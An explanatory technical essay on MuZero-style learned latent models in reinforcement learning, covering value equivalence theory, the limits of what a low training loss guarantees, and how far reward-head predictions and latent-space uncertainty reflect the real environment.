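# Value-equivalent latent models: what their reward predictions represent and whether their uncertainty can be trusted

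## How a MuZero-style agent learns a model and plans with it

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2019. It chooses moves by looking ahead, as chess programs do, but it isn't given the rules of the game. Instead, it learns a model of the game from its own play and searches for moves using that model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero also beat the strongest previous agent in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

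The agent encodes its observations into a vector of numbers, the *latent state*, and uses it to plan. From this vector, the model predicts the reward of the next action, the total reward to expect afterwards, and the action that the search will probably favour. It does not predict what the next screen or board will look like. Such a model is meant to have *value equivalence*, which means that for a chosen set of policies and functions it should give the same Bellman updates as the real environment, even if it is wrong in other ways. The reinforcement learning terms in this definition are explained next.

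### Rewards, values and the Bellman update

At each step $t$ an agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_{t+1}$. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the *reward*. In the simplest setting the reward depends only on the state of the environment and the action:

$$u_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_{t+1})$$

In an Atari game, the reward is the number of points an action scores. In Go, it is 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

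The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \gamma^2 u_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. MuZero uses 0.997 in Atari, so a reward about 230 steps away still counts for half its value.

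A *policy* is a rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

The *value function* of a policy is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows that policy from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

Last comes the *Bellman update*, which takes any guess $v$ at the value function and improves it by looking one step ahead:

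$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

If the initial guess is zero everywhere, one update turns it into the expected next reward, a second takes in the next two rewards, and so on. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) recall in *Proper Value Equivalence* that repeated updates converge to $v_\pi$ from any initial guess. Each update requires the rewards and the next states, but the agent has no formula for either, so model-based reinforcement learning uses learned predictions instead.

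### The parts of the model

MuZero replaces the simulator that AlphaZero uses to get the next position with three neural functions, which are trained together and share one set of weights, $\theta$.

The *representation function* turns observations into the first latent state:

$$z^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

In Atari, MuZero's representation function takes the last 32 frames, at 96 by 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them. It outputs a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 numbers in total. In chess, the input covers the last 100 positions because the agent cannot predict draws correctly from the current board alone.

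The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, along with a reward:

$$r^k, z^k = g_\theta(z^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. *Unrolling* the model means applying this function repeatedly along a sequence of actions without new observations. In the original algorithm the function is deterministic, so each action leads to one next latent state.

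The *reward head* outputs the predicted reward $r^k$. Go, chess and shogi have no intermediate rewards, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left the reward term out of training for those games. The reward head of a chess-playing MuZero is therefore untrained, and everything the agent learns about winning is in its value predictions. Questions about what the reward head represents arise only in settings like Atari, where the agent receives rewards during play.

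The *prediction function* supplies the other two outputs:

$$p^k, v^k = f_\theta(z^k)$$

The *value head* gives $v^k$, an estimate of the discounted sum of future rewards from that latent state. The *policy prior* gives $p^k$, a probability for each action. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "policy prior" to distinguish this raw network output from the policy that the agent follows after searching.

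### One decision

To choose a move, the agent encodes its recent observations into $z^0$, the root of a tree that it grows by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation descends from the root, adds one node at the bottom and passes the result back up to the root. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

On the way down, the search picks at every node the action with the highest score:

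$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(z,a) + c \cdot P(z,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)} \,\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found for the action, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the tree. $N$ is the number of visits, and $P$ is the action's probability under the policy prior. With the published constants, the factor $c$ rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, so the second term is a bonus for actions that have a high prior and few visits. At a node with 16 visits, an untried action with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of 2.5, which outweighs any difference in $Q$. If its prior were 0.01, the bonus would be 0.05, and the search may well never try it.

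When the search reaches an action with no node behind it, it adds a node to the tree. It calls the dynamics function once to get the new latent state and the predicted reward for the action, and the prediction function once to get a value and a policy prior for the new node. MuZero uses that value to evaluate the node, whereas older forms of tree search played random moves to the end of the game.

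Then comes the backup. For each latent state $z^k$ on the path, the search adds up the predicted rewards between that state and the leaf $z^l$, and puts the leaf's value at the end:

$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma r^{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r^l + \gamma^{l-k} v^l$$

The search averages this estimate into the $Q$ of the action it took at that node. With predicted rewards of 0 and 1 on a two-step path, a leaf value of 5 and $\gamma = 0.997$, the estimate at the root is 5.97, and more than four fifths of it comes from the value head. The value head usually contributes most of the estimate when the search is short and much of the game remains, because the reward head supplies only the first few terms.

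After the last simulation, the agent samples its action in proportion to the visit counts at the root, raised to a power that makes the choice greedier late in training. The network produces every number in the search except the visit counts. The environment supplies only the observations and the list of legal actions at the root, so deeper in the tree the search can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues accept this because the network quickly learns not to propose actions that never occur in its training data.

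In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model is less accurate for these games.

### One training step

The agent stores its games, and training draws short pieces from the store. Each piece begins at some step $t$ and includes the observations up to that point, the next $K$ actions that the agent really took, and what followed. In all the published experiments $K = 5$. The representation function encodes the observations, the dynamics function unrolls along the five real actions, and the loss compares the predictions at each imagined step with targets from the matching real step:

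$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(u_{t+k},\, r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, \ell^v(v^{\text{target}}_{t+k},\, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\, p^k) \,\right] + \beta \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term only keeps the weights small. The targets of the other three terms differ in how much information about the environment they contain.

The reward target $u_{t+k}$ is pure data: the reward that the agent received at that step. The value target is a mixture,

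$$v^{\text{target}}_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

where $\nu_{t+n}$ is the value that the agent's own search estimated $n$ steps later. In Atari $n$ is 10, so ten real rewards stand beside a search estimate that enters at 97% of its size. (In board games the target is just the final result, with no estimate in it.) The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the distribution of visit counts from the search at that step, so the policy prior learns to imitate in one glance what the search found out slowly. A single gradient step adjusts all the functions together. An error in the reward predicted at the fifth imagined step changes the dynamics function through all five of its applications, and the representation function behind them.

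The model takes observations as input, but this loss doesn't train it to predict them, and no term gives the latent state a target. The loss also doesn't penalise a difference between $z^3$, which the model reaches by three imagined steps, and the latent state that the agent will compute from real observations when it arrives at the same point. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state, which they call the hidden state, has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". They rescale its numbers to lie between 0 and 1, but this only limits their range and doesn't give them a meaning. One could apply any reversible transformation to the latent space, adjust the three functions to match, and get the same predictions.

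The latent state is therefore connected to the environment only through rewards and quantities the agent derives from them, and this connection is weak where rewards are absent. MuZero scored 0 on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where random play also scores 0 and human testers averaged 4,753 points. This is mainly a failure of exploration, but it also leaves the model with almost nothing to fit.

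A variant of the algorithm, *reanalyse*, repeats the search on stored games with the latest network, which gives fresh and usually better policy targets without new play. Trained on 200 million frames per game, it reached a median of 731% of human performance in Atari, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent under the same limit.

### Two other families of latent model

Much of the evidence on uncertainty in latent space comes from agents whose training does constrain the latent state directly.

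Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, learns to reconstruct its observations. Its *recurrent state-space model* keeps a latent state in two pieces, a deterministic memory that carries the past forward and a random part that the model samples at each step. *DreamerPro* (2021) sets out the objective, which in simplified notation rewards the model at each step for

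$$\log p(o_t \mid z_t) + \log p(u_t \mid z_t) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid \text{past}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid \text{past})\big)$$

The first term is high when a decoder can rebuild the image from the latent state, and the second when the model predicts the reward well. The third measures the difference between the latent state the model predicts before seeing the new image and the one it estimates after seeing it. Both the first and the third tie the latent state to observations. *MuDreamer* (2024) says that in the standard Dreamer, all information about the observations has to pass through the model's hidden state. Dreamer also plans differently from MuZero. It trains a policy network and a value network on long imagined sequences beforehand, then acts by running the policy instead of searching a tree.

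*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) mentions that a decoder helps with interpretation as well as learning. A person can decode an imagined latent state and look at the picture. MuZero has no decoder, so its latent states can't be inspected this way.

*Joint-embedding* models drop both the pictures and the reward. They learn to predict their own future latent states. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a compact example, with an encoder that maps each frame to a vector $z_t$ and a predictor that guesses the next vector from $z_t$ and the action. The loss has two terms:

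$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The second term, SIGReg, prevents collapse, in which the encoder maps every frame to the same vector and the first term, the prediction error, falls to zero without the model learning anything useful. SIGReg projects the latent vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along them. MuZero does not need such a term as long as rewards vary, because a constant latent state cannot predict values that differ.

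The model is trained without reward, so it has no reward head. At planning time, a person supplies an image of the goal. The planner encodes the image and searches for the action sequence whose predicted final latent state is closest to the encoded goal, using distance in latent space as a proxy for progress. *LeWAM* (2026) keeps the reward-free training and adds a policy learned jointly with the latent dynamics from recorded trajectories.

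Images constrain Dreamer's latent space at every step, so a result about, for example, error estimates in that space may not carry over to MuZero. In MuZero, two very different scenes can have similar latent states because they lead to the same rewards.

### Forerunners and present standing

MuZero grew out of the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks. The Predictron learned an abstract model to predict value without choosing actions. Value Prediction Networks added actions and a simple lookahead search, but had no policy prior. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later described all three with one theory.

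Variants of MuZero soon followed. Some changed the search so that it works with very few simulations. EfficientZero learned to play Atari games from limited data, and another version controlled the bit rate in video compression. An extension to games of chance dropped the deterministic dynamics function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its search tree as having an extra node, between the agent's action and the next state, that represents the situation before the dice are rolled.

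The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats MuZero as one of the field's main topics, alongside model-based and offline learning. Research on the method continues in at least two directions. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) addresses planning across many tasks with a single world model. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for MuZero-style learning in a setting simple enough to allow them, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Such guarantees are still a research topic seven years after the algorithm appeared, which suggests that theory has lagged well behind practice. Much new work on world models takes other approaches. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) presents joint-embedding models as a third approach alongside two generative ones, and lists several recent papers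 on why they support planning.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two questions

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons that call for different responses. Suppose a slot machine has an unknown chance of paying out, and every chance between 0 and 1 initially seems equally likely. After 7 wins in 10 pulls, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of about 0.67, give or take 0.13. After 700 wins in 1,000 pulls, the estimate is 0.70, give or take 0.014. This uncertainty about the machine's chance of paying out is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limited data and shrinks as more data arrives. Even so, the next pull still has about a 30% chance of losing, and this randomness, which no amount of data can remove, is *aleatoric uncertainty*.

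A planner that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty may avoid a gamble whose odds it has measured well, or trust a high estimate based on almost no experience. MuZero's deterministic model provides neither kind, because the reward and value it passes to the search are single numbers. Dreamer samples its latent states, so it can generate several possible futures, but a single trained model can still be confidently wrong about how likely those futures are in states the agent has rarely visited. Joint-embedding models usually use a deterministic predictor, as MuZero does. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a probabilistic version, supported so far only by theory and toy experiments. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires extra machinery, most often several models trained on the same data. The spread of their predictions, called *ensemble disagreement*, serves as the estimate.

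Users of a MuZero-style agent would like it to have an *inspectable objective*, a component they can read to learn what the agent will pursue, including in situations it has not yet met. The reward head is a candidate because it predicts a reward for any latent state and action. However, it is trained only against rewards on paths the agent took, so it is unclear whether it can serve this purpose. Users would also like a warning when a plan is based on guesswork. The agent makes its estimates in a state space it learned for its own use, so uncertainty measured in that space may not track real uncertainty about what will happen.

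## Value equivalence: which models the training objective accepts

Many different models can match the targets in MuZero's training loss equally well while differing in everything else. The theory of value equivalence describes this set of models, so it shows how much we can infer about a model's contents from a low training loss.

### Matching the Bellman updates

In the theory, a model is a pair $\tilde m = (\tilde r, \tilde p)$, where $\tilde r$ predicts the reward for each state and action and $\tilde p$ gives the probability of each next state. The theory takes the true state as given, whereas MuZero has to build its latent state from observations. Using $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ in place of the real rewards and transitions gives the model's own Bellman update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, *The Value Equivalence Principle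 for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* defines the class of value-equivalent models as

$$\mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) = \{\, \tilde m : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V} \,\}$$

Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability, and the function $v$ is 2 at A and 4 at B. The update uses only the average of these values, which is 3. A model that always moves to a third state C, with $v(C) = 3$, gives the same average, so it belongs to the class if its rewards are also right. Adding a second function that is 0 at A and B but 1 at C excludes this model, because the second function's average is 0 in the environment and 1 in the model.

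The class never grows when policies or functions join the two sets, and it usually shrinks. For a finite environment with known rewards, there is a bound on how many dimensions of freedom remain in the transition probabilities:

$$\dim \le |\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of independent policies and $k$ the number of independent functions. With 100 states and 4 actions, an unconstrained model has 39,600 free dimensions. Four policies and ten functions leave at most 36,000. Four policies and 100 functions leave none, so only the true environment remains. Four policies are enough because a set of policies that each always take a different action covers everything any policy could do. With a single policy, even 100 functions leave up to 30,000 dimensions free, because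 one policy is not enough to separate the effects of all four actions.

A larger class of value-equivalent models helps an agent whose network is too small to represent the whole environment. Models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. Maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one, because it uses capacity on details that don't affect values. In experiments on a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, models fitted for value equivalence led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially when the models were small.

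The same work suggests that MuZero fits the definition, with the sampled action sequences acting as the policies and the outputs of the value head and the policy prior acting as the functions. Of the five algorithms it compares, only MuZero uses many policies and many functions, which may partly explain its stronger results.

### Proper value equivalence

A model can also be wrong about each single step and right about several steps together. Grimm and colleagues therefore define an order-$k$ class, in which the model has to match the environment only after $k$ Bellman updates:

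$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) = \{\, \tilde m : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k_\pi v = \mathcal{T}^k_\pi v \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V} \,\}$$

If Bellman updates always map functions in the set to other functions in the set, a model that passes at order $k$ also passes at every multiple of $k$, because the matching $k$-step update can be repeated. A model that passes at a multiple of $k$ may not pass at $k$, so the class of accepted models can grow with the order.

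Because repeated updates converge to $v_\pi$ from any starting function, the choice of functions no longer matters as $k$ goes to infinity. The limit is the class of *proper value-equivalent* models:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\, \tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi \,\}$$

Only the true environment satisfies order-one equivalence for all policies and all functions. Many models can satisfy proper value equivalence for all policies, including some whose errors in predicted reward offset their errors in predicted transitions. Grimm and colleagues trained 120 randomly initialised models on a maze with random transitions and found that models trained with higher orders ended up further apart. One proper value-equivalent model predicted diagonal moves, which the environment does not allow, yet it gave every policy the correct value.

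A model that gives every deterministic policy its true value is good enough for planning. It ranks those policies correctly, and in a finite environment at least one of them is optimal, so an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee doesn't require correct values for stochastic policies, which choose actions at random. Grimm and colleagues construct a three-state model that gives correct values for every deterministic policy but incorrect values for some stochastic ones.

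Without further information about the environment, no larger value-equivalence class gives this guarantee. If the set of policies leaves out even one deterministic policy, that policy might be the only optimal one, and a model could underestimate its value without violating any constraint. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has $4^{100}$ (about $10^{60}$) deterministic policies, too many for training to check one by one.

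### The broken vase

A robot has to cross a room. The short route takes one step and knocks over a vase if the vase is still standing, while the detour takes two steps and avoids the vase. The robot's only reward is 1 on arrival, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The short route is therefore worth 1 and the detour 0.9, whether or not the vase is already broken.

At the starting point, the camera image with the vase intact differs from the one with it broken. But if the robot's behaviour does not depend on the vase, the reward, value and policy targets can be the same for both images. An encoder can then map both images to one latent state without increasing the loss.

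Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. They split the state into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and assume that the value of every policy in the set depends only on $x$. Here $x$ is the robot's position and $y$ is the condition of the vase. For each possible value of $y$, their proof constructs a model that predicts rewards and positions correctly but sets $y$ to that value after every step. One such model always leaves the vase intact, even if the robot has just knocked it over, and another always leaves it broken, yet both are proper value-equivalent. The assumption rules out some policies, such as one that takes the detour only when the vase is intact, because their value depends on the vase. An agent that acts only on the merged latent state could not follow such a policy anyway.

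The merged state doesn't hurt performance on the original task, but it can once the reward depends on the vase. Suppose the robot's owner later adds a penalty of 0.4 for breaking an intact vase and retrains only the reward head. With the vase intact, the short route is now worth 0.6, so the robot should take the detour. But the reward head receives the same latent state whether or not the vase is intact, so it can at best learn the average penalty. If the vase is intact in 20% of the new data, that average is 0.08. The short route then appears to be worth 0.92, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

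No other function of the merged latent state could do better, including a classifier trained later to detect broken vases. The owner would have to retrain the encoder on the original images, which still show the vase. The information can also be lost later, in the dynamics function. If the encoder keeps track of the vase but the dynamics function does not, a person could tell from the first latent state that the vase is intact, but not from the imagined states whether a plan breaks it.

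Training doesn't force the model to represent the two situations identically, and a large network may well retain some information about the vase by accident. The model would have to distinguish them if the vase affected later rewards, for example because spilled water slowed the robot down. When the vase has no such effect, the model can reach a low loss whether or not it distinguishes them.

### What a low MuZero loss guarantees

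MuZero does not minimise the proper value equivalence error directly, but Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified version of its loss puts an upper limit on that error. Their version drops the policy term and uses squared errors for the other two:

$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ \big(v^{\text{target}}_{t+k} - v^k\big)^2 + \big(u_{t+k+1} - r^{k+1}\big)^2 \right]$$

The result is

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s_t)\right] \ \ge\ \lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^K_\pi v_\pi \rVert^2$$

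The right-hand side is zero when the model's $K$-step update leaves the true value function unchanged, a condition equivalent to proper value equivalence for the policy $\pi$. Both sides are averages over the states that $\pi$ visits.

The proof first uses the fact that an average squared error is at least the square of the average error. A low loss therefore means the predicted rewards and values are right on average at each imagined step. The proof then splits the error on the right into two parts. The first is the gap between the value head and the true value function, which the loss controls by comparing the value head with its own $n$-step target. The second is the gap between the model's multi-step update of the value head and the environment's, which the loss controls through the intermediate rewards and the value at step $K$.

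The derivation assumes that the value from the tree search equals the output of the value head. It also assumes that the data come from the long-run distribution of states under one policy, which excludes old games played by earlier policies. Finally, it assumes that the value head's largest error is at most a fixed factor $g$ times its average error. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation leaves out many details of MuZero.

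The constant $C$ is large. With MuZero's Atari settings ($K = 5$, $n = 10$, $\gamma = 0.997$) and $g$ at its lowest possible value of 1, it is about 4,800. An average loss of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the error is below about 7. In a random environment the loss can't reach zero, because the targets vary. The bound helps explain why the training works, but it can't be used to certify a particular model.

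A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the policy the agent followed while collecting data, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. During a search, the agent evaluates action sequences that this policy would seldom choose, and the accuracy of trained models on those sequences has to be measured. Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by storing past versions of the policy and its value function and training the model to predict those values too. Over 500 million frames on 57 Atari games, this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score.

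### Approximate value equivalence

No trained network satisfies these equations exactly. In 2022, Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, replaced the equality with a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\lVert \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k_\pi v - \mathcal{T}^k_\pi v \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The norm is the largest error over all states. If a model passes this test for all policies, and the set of functions includes their value functions, the model's value for any policy is off by at most $\epsilon / (1-\gamma^k)$. The policy with the highest value in the model is then worse than the true optimum by at most twice that amount, because the model's value may be too high for that policy and too low for the optimal one.

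With $\gamma = 0.997$, a one-step error of 0.01 can grow to an error of about 3.3 in the values and a planning loss of about 6.7. If the model instead has a total error of 0.01 over ten steps, the planning loss is at most about 0.68. The ten-step requirement is stricter, however, because ten one-step errors of 0.01 can add up to much more than 0.01.

The tolerance also affects which functions to train on. A model that is within $\epsilon$ for some functions is within $\epsilon$ for any weighted average of them, but the error can grow for combinations with large positive and negative weights, or for functions unrelated to the original ones. In the exact theory, adding functions can only make the requirement stricter, but with approximation, a small network that has to fit more functions may also fit each one worse. Grimm and colleagues found cases where a low-capacity agent performed better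 with a model that fit fewer functions more accurately.

### When the loss favours the wrong model

The bounds above show what follows if the model's errors are small, but not whether minimising a loss on sampled data leads to the right model. In stochastic environments, it sometimes leads to the wrong one.

Work on this question started from *value-aware model learning*, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, before the term "value equivalence" existed. Their original method picks a model whose worst error is small over a whole family of possible value functions. Farahmand's iterative version of 2018, IterVAML, uses only the agent's current value estimate $V$:

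$$\left( \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[V(\hat s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[V(s')\right] \right)^2$$

The first average is over the model's next states and the second is over the environment's. If the difference is zero and the rewards are right, the two Bellman updates of $V$ agree, so this loss accepts exactly the value-equivalent models for $V$.

In practice, the agent sees one real next state at a time and often draws one from the model as well. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, study the effect of replacing the averages with such samples. They call a loss calibrated if minimising it also minimises the quantity it stands in for. For models that sample their next state, they prove that neither the sampled version of IterVAML nor the MuZero loss is calibrated. The sampled loss contains an extra term,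 the variance of $V$ over the model's predictions, so training favours models with too little randomness.

For example, suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the model can also predict a third state worth 4. The correct model samples its next state independently of the environment, so the two values match half the time and differ by 10 the other half, for an average squared error of 50. A model that always predicts the state worth 4 has an average squared error of 26. The second model has the lower loss, even though its expected value is 4 and the true one is 5.

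Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance of its predictions and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the correct model's error falls from 50 to 25, while the other model's error stays at 26 because its predictions don't vary. The correction is possible because the agent can sample its own model repeatedly, whereas it usually can't return to the same real state and draw another outcome.

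The MuZero loss has a second problem, because it trains the value head along with the model. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be one worth 0 or one worth 10. A stochastic model may sample the state worth 0 when the real next state was the one worth 10, and the loss then compares the value of the first with a target from the second. This moves the values of both states towards 5, even if the model is perfect. Subtracting the variance corrects the average over the possible next states but doesn't guarantee that each state's value is correct, which a planner needs. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the variance-corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately with an ordinary one-step or multi-step target from real states.

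The original MuZero avoids both problems because its dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues list MuZero with a deterministic model as calibrated even when the environment is random. They also prove that a deterministic latent model can give the correct expected value one step ahead under conditions that include continuous transitions, a connected state space and an encoder that never merges two states. Roughly, if the possible outcomes are worth 0 and 10, a continuous value function must pass through 5 somewhere between them, and the model can predict a latent state there.

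That latent state may not correspond to anything that could happen next, and the planner treats it the same as a guaranteed outcome worth 5.

The experiments partly support the correction. On small random environments with a fixed policy and known rewards, the corrected IterVAML loss gave the lowest value errors except where transitions were almost deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also trained latent-model agents on seven simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies. Unlike the original MuZero, these agents also had a loss for predicting the next latent state. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Although the simulator is deterministic, models that sample their next state did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks. A deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks.

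### What has a proof

*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* proves that, for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, a MuZero-style learner can find a nearly optimal controller from data without training the latent state to reconstruct observations.

The learner applies random controls and records one long trajectory. At each step, it adds up the costs over the next few steps and fits this total as a quadratic function of recent observations and controls, which gives it an encoder. It then fits the total cost from one step later and derives the latent dynamics from the result. Finally, it uses standard equations to compute the best controller for the learned model. With high probability, this controller's excess cost is below a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the trajectory's length.

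The algorithm is much simpler than MuZero. It fits the encoder and the dynamics separately and uses no neural networks or tree search. It needs more data than methods that learn from the observations directly, because a single cost carries less information than a vector of observations.

The analysis also identifies a problem called coordinate misalignment. In the proof's coordinates, the total cost depends only on the length of the latent vector, so $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ give the same cost. Predicting costs can therefore recover the latent state only up to a rotation or reflection. If the learner predicts just one step ahead, the encoder and the dynamics may end up with different rotations, and the predicted next state will not match the one the encoder produces. The algorithm fits an extra matrix to align them. MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead with the same dynamics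 function.

Apart from this rotation, the learner accurately estimates the entire hidden state from costs alone. This result relies on the assumption that every direction of the hidden state eventually affects the cost. A vase that never affects the cost would violate this assumption, and the matrix from which the learner builds its encoder would contain no information about the vase, however long the trajectory.

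## How far training fixes what the reward head says

A value is a sum of rewards over many steps, so different rewards can add up to the same value. A model can therefore satisfy proper value equivalence even if many of its predicted rewards are wrong. MuZero also trains its reward head on recorded rewards, which rules out many of these errors, but only for action sequences like the ones in the data.

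### Right values from wrong rewards

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. A gives a reward of 0 and leads to B. B gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself forever. The value of B is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Now consider a model in which every state leads back to itself, with the reward

$$\tilde r(s) = (1-\gamma)\, v_\pi(s)$$

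This reward is 0.9 at A and 1 at B. Each state repeats its reward for ever, so its value in the model is

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\, v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s)$$

because the powers of $\gamma$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The values are 9 and 10 again. The model is properly value-equivalent, but it predicts a reward of 0.9 in a state that gives none, and it never moves from A to B.

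Grimm and colleagues use looping models like this in their proofs, where the real environment is a ring of states with one action in each. With one action per state there is only one policy, so the looping model has the right values for every policy. The same holds for A and B. In an environment where the agent has a choice of actions, this looping model would fail if the set included a second policy with different values, because it gives all actions in a state the same value. Even then, training would not fully determine the reward predictions in any part of the environment where the agent's choices don't affect its return.

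Other wrong transitions work too. For a single policy, one can choose any transitions and then set the rewards to make up the difference:

$$\tilde r(s) = v_\pi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[v_\pi(s')\right]$$

If the model sends both states to A, the rewards become 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 at A and 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 at B. The model can therefore have correct values while predicting a reward of either 1 or 1.9 at B, depending on which state it sends B to.

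Matching the total reward over a fixed number of steps doesn't determine the individual rewards either. Suppose a ring of three states gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the others. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three-step returns are 1, 0.81 and 0.9. Grimm and colleagues' looping model spreads each return evenly over three steps by dividing it by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which gives rewards of about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. The ring and the looping model then have the same three-step returns, and both are back in their starting state after three steps, so their three-step Bellman updates agree for every function. The wrong rewards can be detected only by comparing the two over a different number of steps, such as one.

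### What the reward targets cover

MuZero's loss compares the predicted reward with the recorded reward at each step. At A the recorded reward is 0 and the looping model predicts 0.9, so every visit to A adds a squared error of 0.81, even though the value is correct. If the reward at A is fixed at 0, the value of 9 is consistent only if the next latent state has a value of 10, so the reward target also constrains the transitions.

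*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) describes Reanalyse as renewing only the policy and value targets. Reanalyse can't supply new rewards, because the search simulates the actions that the agent didn't take instead of taking them in the environment.

This leaves most action sequences without a target. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, five-action sequences can follow any given moment, and a recorded game contains only one of them. Training also unrolls the model for only five steps, while the search can go deeper. At the sixth step, the reward head receives a latent state produced by applying the dynamics function five times, starting from the encoded observation. In training, it never received a state produced by more than four applications.

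Suppose state A also has a lever that the agent has never pulled. A reward head that predicts 0 for the lever and one that predicts 50 have the same training loss. Training the value head can't show which is right, because its targets come from the same games. A wrong reward prediction can even affect those targets, because they include estimates from a search that adds up predicted rewards along imagined paths.

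Further play corrects some of these errors. If the reward head predicts 50 for the lever and the policy prior gives the search some chance of trying it, the agent will probably pull the lever and add the real reward to its data. If the head predicts −50, the agent will probably leave the lever alone, so the error can last. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't correct either error this way.

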